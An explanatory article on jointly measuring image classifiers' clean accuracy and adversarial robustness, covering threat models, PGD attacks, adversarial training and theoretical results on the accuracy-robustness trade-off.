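# Measuring a classifier's generalisation and adversarial robustness together

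## What are generalisation and robustness, and how is each measured now?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from data instead of having them written by hand. Developers collect inputs whose correct labels they already know, called the training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match most of those labels. Then they count how often the network is right on the test data, which they kept out of training.

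Generalisation is success on inputs not used in training. Researchers in this field mostly use "robustness" to mean success on inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the strongest alteration the evaluator could find within a stated limit.

A high score on generalisation does not guarantee a high score on robustness, or the reverse. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) compared variants of one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. One variant had a clean accuracy of 86.81% and a robust accuracy of 76.63%. Changing a single design setting raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Choosing between the two by clean accuracy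 alone would select the variant that an attacker can fool on nearly every picture.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces this weakness from work published in 1988, through spam filters in 2004, to 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. These often look unchanged to a person. Some also work outside the computer. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

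### Natural risk and robust risk

Suppose that pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from some source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution $D$. The natural risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh pair from that source:

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and natural risk is then just the probability of an error on new data. Robust risk lets an attacker alter each input before the classifier receives it:

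$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

*WAT* (2023), a paper on training classifiers to resist attack, gives both formulas in essentially this form. The expression under the "max" is the perturbation budget, which lets the attacker replace $x$ with any $x'$ within a distance ε of it. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker picks the worst $x'$ separately for every input, and an input counts as an error if the classifier gets even one permitted $x'$ wrong. This is a much harsher test than random noise. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so robust risk is never lower than natural risk, and the two are equal when ε is zero, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

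Evaluators can't compute either risk exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they average over a test set. With 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.3 percentage points when accuracy is near 90% and about 0.5 when it is near 50%. The larger difficulty with robust risk is that the evaluator also has to solve the maximisation, and no one can try every $x'$ for an image with thousands of pixel values. A search that finds no successful alteration does not prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

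The generalisation gap is a classifier's error on new data minus its error on the training data. A classifier with 1% error on its training pictures and 6% on new ones has a gap of five percentage points. The robust generalisation gap is the same difference when every training and test input is under attack.

### What the attacker may do

Robust risk and robust accuracy are meaningful only under a stated threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists a missing or vague threat model among the flaws that can completely invalidate a result.

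The attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one. NIST sorts the attacker's knowledge of the system into three grades: full knowledge (white-box), partial knowledge (grey-box), and little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs (black-box). Academic evaluations usually assume the white-box case. Real attackers seldom know that much, but a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should survive a less informed one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends adaptive attacks, which evaluators design against the particular defence under test.

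Robust risk covers only evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs at test time. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can mount poisoning attacks, and a classifier with high robust accuracy may have no protection against those.

Image papers mostly use one of two distances to define the attacker's budget. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single number in them. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget for these pictures is 8/255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to eight of the 255 steps in brightness. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker move one number halfway across its range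 or every number by about 2.3/255.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets each permit alterations that the other forbids. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the published results of 186 defended image classifiers and calls the ℓ2 budget the weaker threat. The 20 CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ2 list average 76.36% robust accuracy, against 53.44% for the 98 on the ℓ∞ list.

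Distances of this kind suit images better than other inputs, because a small numerical change to an image usually leaves its content unchanged. An attacker who alters a malicious program, for example, needs it to keep running. NIST notes that applying image-classification methods directly to such data produces examples that could not exist in practice.

### Searching for the worst alteration

The standard white-box search uses the gradient of the loss, as training does. Developers train a network by computing this gradient with respect to the parameters, which shows whether to increase or decrease each parameter to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient's sign for each number in the picture shows whether increasing or decreasing that number would raise the loss.

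The fast gradient sign method takes one step: move every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects itself along the way:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale climbs to 108 if the gradient is positive for four steps in a row. A fifth step in the same direction takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. After that it can stay at 108 or move back, depending on how changes to the other pixels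 have affected the loss.

The loss has many peaks inside the budget, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearest. Evaluators therefore run it several times from random starting points and count an input as misclassified if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a typical protocol, with 20 steps and three restarts. Under this protocol, a network trained only on unaltered data classified none of 10,000 test inputs correctly at a budget of either 0.1 or 0.2.

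In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The loss peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD, though they conceded that their runs might have missed isolated higher peaks.

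### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that alteration. In practice, the developer takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each, and updates the network on the altered pictures with their original, correct labels. The next batch needs fresh alterations because the network has changed. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

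The quantity inside the brackets is the robust risk again, but with a smooth loss. An error count is flat between jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Developers therefore train on the smooth loss and report error counts afterwards.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to label unaltered pictures. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to every alteration within the budget, because PGD solves the inner maximisation of the min-max problem only approximately. An exact solution with a loss near zero would give that guarantee.

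### Several questions under one word

"Does it generalise?" can mean at least four things for a classifier like this.

In the textbook sense, generalisation is how well a classifier performs on new inputs from the same source as its training data, and clean accuracy on a test set measures it. Accuracy on the same test inputs under the kind of attack the developer used in training shows whether robustness also carries over to new inputs. It often carries over only in part. In Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the established training methods had robust accuracy 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

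Researchers call a change in the source of the data a distribution shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists changes in lighting, weather, background colour, rotation and scale, all of which cause misclassification. None of them fits the form "original picture plus a small δ". Rotating a photograph by ten degrees, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, though a viewer still recognises the object. Robust accuracy within a small ε therefore does not measure how well a classifier handles these shifts.

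A classifier may also face attacks that its developer did not plan for. A network trained against ℓ∞ alterations may meet ℓ2 ones, or an attacker who ignores distances altogether. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images rather than computing gradients.

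### What papers report in 2026

According to Bunzel, researchers usually evaluate a new defence by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Bunzel calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness "inherently two-dimensional" and declines to combine the two into a single score.

Many papers report more than two accuracy figures. Habibi and colleagues tested a classifier with 86.81% clean accuracy and reported its robust accuracy under several attacks. That accuracy was 82.11% under PGD with the ℓ2 budget, 81.81% under a black-box attack that uses no gradients, 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for classifiers with built-in randomness, and 76.10% under PGD with the ℓ∞ budget. It dropped to 70.59% on images altered to fool a different network. That test used the same ℓ∞ budget as AutoAttack, so the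 true robust accuracy cannot be much above 70.59%, and the headline AutoAttack figure is about six points too high. Habibi and colleagues say they do not treat the AutoAttack result as the worst case.

The same column heading can also refer to different tests. In Luo and colleagues' tables, "AA" means AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the CIFAR-10 figures run from 51% to 55%. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use the same heading for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and their best results are above 70%. The networks differ too, so the two columns are barely comparable.

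An attack success rate is often reported alongside the accuracies, and the ranking of two classifiers can depend on which measure is used. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, classifier A labels 900 correctly before the attack and 630 under it, while classifier B labels 800 and then 600. A is more accurate in both cases, but the attack succeeds on 30% of the images A first labelled correctly and on only 25% of those B did.

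| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
| Robust accuracy | 63% | 60% | A |
| Attack success rate, out of images correct before the attack | 30% | 25% | B |
| Attack success rate, out of all images | 37% | 40% | A |

The attacker flips 270 of A's 900 correct images (30%) and 200 of B's 800 (25%), so B is ahead when the success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips. This is the more common way to count, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that it separates the effect of the attack from mistakes the classifier makes anyway. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns classifiers that identify a transmitter from its radio signal, instead divides by all test signals. If images that were wrong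 to begin with stay wrong, that success rate equals one minus robust accuracy, and A is ahead again. Two papers that both report a "success rate" can therefore rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

With the more common count, the three numbers obey a simple identity:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

For A that is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Robust accuracy therefore combines the two properties and is not independent of clean accuracy, though it is easy to forget this when the two are reported side by side.

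B is more robust in the sense that an attacker is less likely to change its correct answers. But A is the better classifier to deploy at this budget, because it is more accurate both with and without an attack. A low attack success rate can even result from poor accuracy. If A had mislabelled its 270 fragile images from the start, the attack's success rate would fall from 30% to zero, but A would be no better, since its robust accuracy would stay at 63% and its clean accuracy would drop to 63%.

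The reversal appears in published tables. Wei and colleagues propose two training methods, SCP and SPP. With a small network on CIFAR-10, SCP has the higher clean accuracy (82.69% against 81.90%) and the higher robust accuracy (70.47% against 70.15%), while SPP has the lower attack success rate (14.35% against 14.78%). These margins are probably smaller than the noise. When Habibi and colleagues trained their own classifier five times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Still, Wei and colleagues' table marks the best entry in each column, so it marks the two methods as best on different measures.

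Some papers also report the robust generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy under attack on training and test pictures, which can rank methods differently from the other measures. Luo and colleagues compare two existing methods, SGLR and AWP, on CIFAR-10. SGLR has higher clean accuracy (85.76% against 82.67%) and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack (52.07% against 51.90%), but its gap is wider, at 9.38 points against 6.90. They measure the gap with ten-step PGD, under which SGLR scores 57.53% on test pictures and AWP scores 57.80%. Adding the gaps back gives about 66.9% and 64.7% on the training pictures, so nearly all of SGLR's extra gap comes from doing better on the training data. That is a sign of robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack grows on the training pictures without a matching gain on new ones, but it doesn't make SGLR noticeably worse than AWP on the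 test set. A small gap also doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

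## Does a more robust classifier have to be less accurate?

Classifiers that withstand attacks usually do worse on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared each defended network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the defended networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 counting only exact design matches. The defended network had higher clean accuracy in two of 184 comparisons, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

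The same trade-off appears within a single training method. Zhang and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, raising the weight on robustness each time. From the lowest weight to the highest, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same procedure lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the size of the trade-off varies greatly with the data.

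A joint measure needs a top score, and the right one depends on whether greater robustness must reduce accuracy. If some classifier could reach 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy, then 100% on both is the obvious target. If none could, even the best possible classifier would fall short of that target, by an unknown amount.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues begin with an identity. Take a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, that computes a score $f(x)$ and answers +1 when the score is positive. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. An input can count towards robust error in two ways. Either the classifier already mislabels the input, in which case the attacker need do nothing, or it labels the input correctly and the attacker can push it across the boundary, which takes a boundary within ε. No input falls into both groups,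 so the shares add:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

The boundary error $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary. Classifier A in the previous section had a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 27%, and classifier B had 20% for both. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its natural error is therefore 6.4% and its boundary error 18.3%, so it correctly labels about three quarters of the images it misclassifies under attack when they are not attacked.

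Natural error and boundary error do not determine each other. Natural error depends on which side of the boundary the inputs fall, while boundary error depends on how many lie close to it. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, so its boundary error is zero however many inputs it misclassifies.

### Ten stripes

Zhang and colleagues use this last fact to construct an example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes. Inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

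The Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input, classifies every unaltered input correctly by following the stripes. But every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can change the classifier's prediction on all of them.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
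| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

No classifier can get below 50% robust error here. The input 0.23 is negative and 0.33 is positive, but the attacker can move either to 0.28. Whatever label the classifier gives 0.28 is wrong for one of the two. Every input has a partner like this, so at least half the inputs count as errors. Choosing by robust accuracy alone would then lead to a classifier that ignores its input.

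The example depends heavily on the stripes being as narrow as the budget. If the budget shrinks to 0.01 and the ten stripes stay the same, the attacker can fool the classifier that follows the stripes only on inputs within 0.01 of one of the nine borders between them. That classifier now has a robust error of 18%, which the same pairing argument shows to be the minimum, while the one that always answers "positive" is still at 50%. The most accurate classifier is now also the most robust. Much of the debate is about whether real data, at the budgets researchers use, are more like stripes as narrow as the budget or stripes much wider than it.

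### The case that the conflict is inherent

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known argument that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict on some data. In their example, one feature of each input is a strong but imperfect clue to the label, and all the others are weak clues. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) restate the example to dispute it in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

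For example, suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of 3,071 weak features is a noisy reading with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.05 for positive inputs and −0.05 for negative ones. A single reading predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average is right about 99.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from every reading of a positive input, which moves the centre to −0.05 and makes the average wrong about 99.7% of the time. The same attack only turns the strong feature from 1 into 0.9, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. One that uses the weak features can be more accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker can make those features mislead it.

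This is still the standard account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, states it as an informal theorem that on some distributions, every robust classifier must ignore the weak features and lose clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) presents it alongside the related view of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the conflict to features that are useful for ordinary classification but sensitive to small changes to the input.

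Other theorems don't need a specially built distribution. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best robust classifiers for two and three classes that each follow a bell curve. They found a trade-off that grows when one class is much more common than another. More data does not remove it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that on such data, under the conditions of its theorem, adversarial training leaves clean error strictly above the Bayes error even with unlimited examples. (The Bayes error is the error of the Bayes classifier, the lowest that any classifier can reach.)

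A nonzero loss of accuracy may still be tiny, however. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bounded the distance between the boundaries of the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, for problems with two labels and no restriction on the choice of classifier. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with a result of Preetum Nakkiran, who found a problem on which every linear classifier with near-zero clean error has a robust error near 100%. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of linear classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

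Morris and colleagues' bound limits how far the decision boundary moves, and the accuracy lost depends on how much data lies between the old and new positions. The bound also requires the probabilities of the two labels to change continuously near the boundary, so it doesn't apply to the stripes. Still, it makes the theorems about an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness less alarming, because for a fixed problem of this kind the unavoidable loss of accuracy shrinks to zero as the perturbation budget does.

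Part of the accuracy loss that developers see with robust classifiers may come from picking the wrong one. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that several classifiers can tie for the lowest possible robust error but differ in clean accuracy. In one of Frank's example distributions, 10% of inputs are negative and spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The other 90% are positive and spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. When an attacker can shift each input by up to 1/8, three classifiers compare as follows.

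| Inputs the classifier labels negative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| From −1/8 to 1/8 | 95% | 90% |
| From −1/4 to 1/4 (the Bayes classifier) | 100% | 80% |

The middle classifier labels half of the negative inputs correctly when there is no attack. An attacker can push all of those inputs out of the narrow band but cannot push any positive input into it, so robust accuracy is no worse than for the classifier that never answers "negative". Clean accuracy can therefore rise from 90% to 95% without reducing robust accuracy, but raising it from 95% to 100% reduces robust accuracy by ten points.

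If the conflict is inherent, the right target is the frontier of achievable pairs of clean and robust accuracy, where no classifier can raise one without lowering the other. A joint measure should penalise a classifier for falling short of this frontier. The choice of a point along it is the user's judgement, and depends on how much they worry about attacks.

### Whether the definition creates the conflict

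In the striped example with the budget of 0.1, the attacker defeats the accurate classifier by moving an input from 0.33 to 0.29. The classifier answers "negative", and this counts as a mistake under robust error because the input started out positive. But 0.29 is negative, so it is odd to call that answer wrong.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the trade-off to this convention. They work with probabilities rather than single labels. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ given input $x$, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the classifier assigns. The usual robust error, in their notation, is

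$$R_{\mathrm{Madry}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $B(x)$ is the neighbourhood the attacker may use, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The formula compares the classifier's answer at $x'$ with the truth at $x$, so it rewards a classifier for giving the same answer across the whole neighbourhood. Pang and colleagues change one symbol to get the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

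$$R_{\mathrm{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The error now compares the prediction at $x'$ with the truth at $x'$. The attacker still looks for the worst point in the neighbourhood, but a classifier that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has zero error.

Under the usual definition of robustness, a classifier that reports the true probabilities does not always score best, and may even lose to one that is wrong on every input. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, and an attacker can change either into the other. The true probability of "cat" is 90% for one and 50% for the other. A classifier that reports these probabilities exactly can then score worse than one that answers 70% for both.

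| Classifier's probabilities of "cat" | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (the truth) | 0.44 | 0 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The usual error is lower for the classifier that blurs the difference between the two inputs. Pang and colleagues found the same effect in a small experiment with one-dimensional inputs and 60,000 training examples. A network trained to minimise the usual error learned probabilities that did not match the true ones, while a network trained to minimise SCORE learned probabilities close to them.

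The obstacle is that SCORE needs the true probabilities at altered inputs, and outside toy problems nobody has those. Pang and colleagues get around this in training by replacing KL with a proper distance $\mathcal{D}$, one that obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the truth at $x'$ to the classifier's answer at $x'$ by way of the truth at $x$ can only lengthen the route, which gives

$$\big|R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{Madry}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{Madry}} + C$$

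where $C$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the neighbourhood. Lowering the usual error therefore lowers a ceiling on SCORE. The left-hand side is a warning, because once the usual error falls below $C$, further reductions push up the floor under SCORE. In the toy problem $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error dropped past that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting.

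They also replaced KL with a squared error in existing training methods and added a million computer-generated images to the training data. Their networks reached the top ranks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. This supports the training method, but it doesn't show that the new definition works as a measure, because RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, which holds the original label fixed.

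Two papers propose similar fixes for classifiers that output a single label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires the label around an input to stay constant only as far as the Bayes classifier's label does, so the Bayes classifier's robust loss equals its ordinary error. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) starts from the case of two points of different classes that are so close together that their neighbourhoods overlap at a large fixed radius. It aims for the most robust classifier among those that match the Bayes classifier's accuracy.

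With definitions like these, the Bayes classifier's accuracy is the right target for both numbers, and that is 100% if the classes don't overlap. The change also makes sense for security. If a criminal alters a phishing page until it no longer steals passwords, a detector that calls the page harmless is correct and shouldn't be penalised. But an evaluator has to know the correct label for every altered input, and *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that its loss can't be estimated directly from a sample, because it depends on the unknown Bayes classifier. In practice, evaluators keep the original label and try to choose a budget so small that the true label never changes within it.

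### How far apart real classes are

Yang and colleagues checked whether the usual budgets are that small. For four image collections, they computed the ℓ∞ distance from every test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.220, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031 (8/255). On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it was 0.110 with the same budget, and on MNIST it was 0.812 with a budget of 0.1. They had to set aside a few duplicate training pictures with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones.

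They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart and the attacker's budget is $r$. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input that the attacker has moved by $r$ is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from any other, so it keeps its label, apart from ties at the exact limit. The theorem does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap and the same input can occur with either label.

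The narrow stripes therefore don't describe these collections. The evidence covers only the pictures in the collections, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes may come closer together than any two sampled pictures do. But only the sampled pictures matter for scoring on a fixed test set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, requiring the label to stay the same within that distance of each picture should almost never force an accurate classifier into an error, so 100% on both measures is a reasonable top mark.

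### Too little data

The nearest-class rule requires knowing where each class lies, but a developer has only examples. Yang and colleagues found that the networks most resistant to attack had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed those gaps for some methods.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require more examples than accuracy does. In their model, an input has $d$ numbers, each with a mean of about 1 or −1, and the signs of these means are reversed between the positive and negative classes. Random noise with a standard deviation of up to about $d^{1/4}$ hides this sign pattern. A single example is still enough to build a classifier with at most 1% clean error. The classifier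 uses the example as a template and checks whether a new input points in the same direction.

The template fails under attack because it is mostly noise. The match between the template and a typical input is about $d$. An attacker who shifts every number in the input by ε against the template reduces the match by ε times the sum of the template's absolute values, which is roughly $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$. This exceeds $d$ when ε is larger than about $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the template resists the attack once $n$ reaches roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, about the same as guessing.

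How much extra data is needed depends on the problem. In a second model, where every input value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but first rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, has been much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their network learned to resist attacks on all its training pictures, but it labelled only 47% of test pictures correctly under attack, compared with about 87% without one.

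In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found a case where robust accuracy requires exponentially more training data than clean accuracy. Each input has $d-1$ features that are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary fixed function of them. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign always equals the label, so reading that sign gives 100% clean accuracy. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists, because small alterations can't flip the ±1 features, which determine the label. But the attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so to be robust the learner must know the function, and it can discover that only by seeing all $2^{d-1}$ combinations of the ±1 features.

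For 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their construction needs only 23 features. The 22 large features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible functions, is at most 50.6%. Each additional feature doubles the data required.

Prach and Lampert found a weaker version of the pattern in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. Removing the 512 largest left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. These small components are useful but easy to overwrite, like the tiny feature. The 16 largest components hold about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network reached only about 43% on them.

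They also varied the amount of training data. Each doubling added about five points of certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out any successful alteration. At that rate, a 30-point rise would take 64 times the data, and probably more, since they expect the gains to shrink as accuracy rises. Changing the network mattered less. One design reached 93.2% clean accuracy when trained with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

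Extra data needn't close the gap in clean performance, though. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied the gap in clean test loss between robust and ordinary classifiers on simple bell-curve data. When the perturbation budget is smaller than each class's distance from the midpoint, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. With a larger budget, it grows with each added example and settles at a positive value. They used a linear loss instead of counting errors, so the result may not carry over to accuracy. It does fit the other evidence that more data helps when the budget is small compared with the separation between classes and can't help otherwise.

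If a shortage of data is the main cause, 100% on both measures remains the right target, but a low score may reflect the size of the training set more than the quality of the method. A comparison of training methods should therefore hold the data fixed, but a buyer choosing between finished classifiers can ignore where their robustness came from. Theory is little help in estimating how much data would be enough. Morris and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee holds with about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, taking a middle value for its constant. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, that number has more than 9,000 digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the real requirement may be far smaller.

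### Limits from overlapping classes

Some inputs have no certain label. A blurred 32 × 32 picture might be a cat or the back of a dog, and if both occur, even the Bayes classifier must sometimes be wrong. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases this unavoidable error. If every input must share its label with its whole neighbourhood, the classifier is in effect learning a copy of the data in which each input is spread over its neighbourhood, so the classes overlap more.

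They tested the idea on Moons, an artificial problem with two interlocking crescents of points whose distribution is known exactly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. They calculated that no classifier could exceed 85.72% robust accuracy, and their best network had a certified accuracy of 84.24%. The limit looks real here, so measuring the network against 100% would understate how close it is to optimal.

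For CIFAR-10 they calculate a cap of 67.49% at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. This is hard to believe, because the most robust network in Bunzel's collection scores 75.28% against AutoAttack at 8/255, and a classifier's true robust accuracy can't be lower at a smaller budget. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since AutoAttack can miss successful alterations, but it would have to have missed them on nearly 8% of the images.

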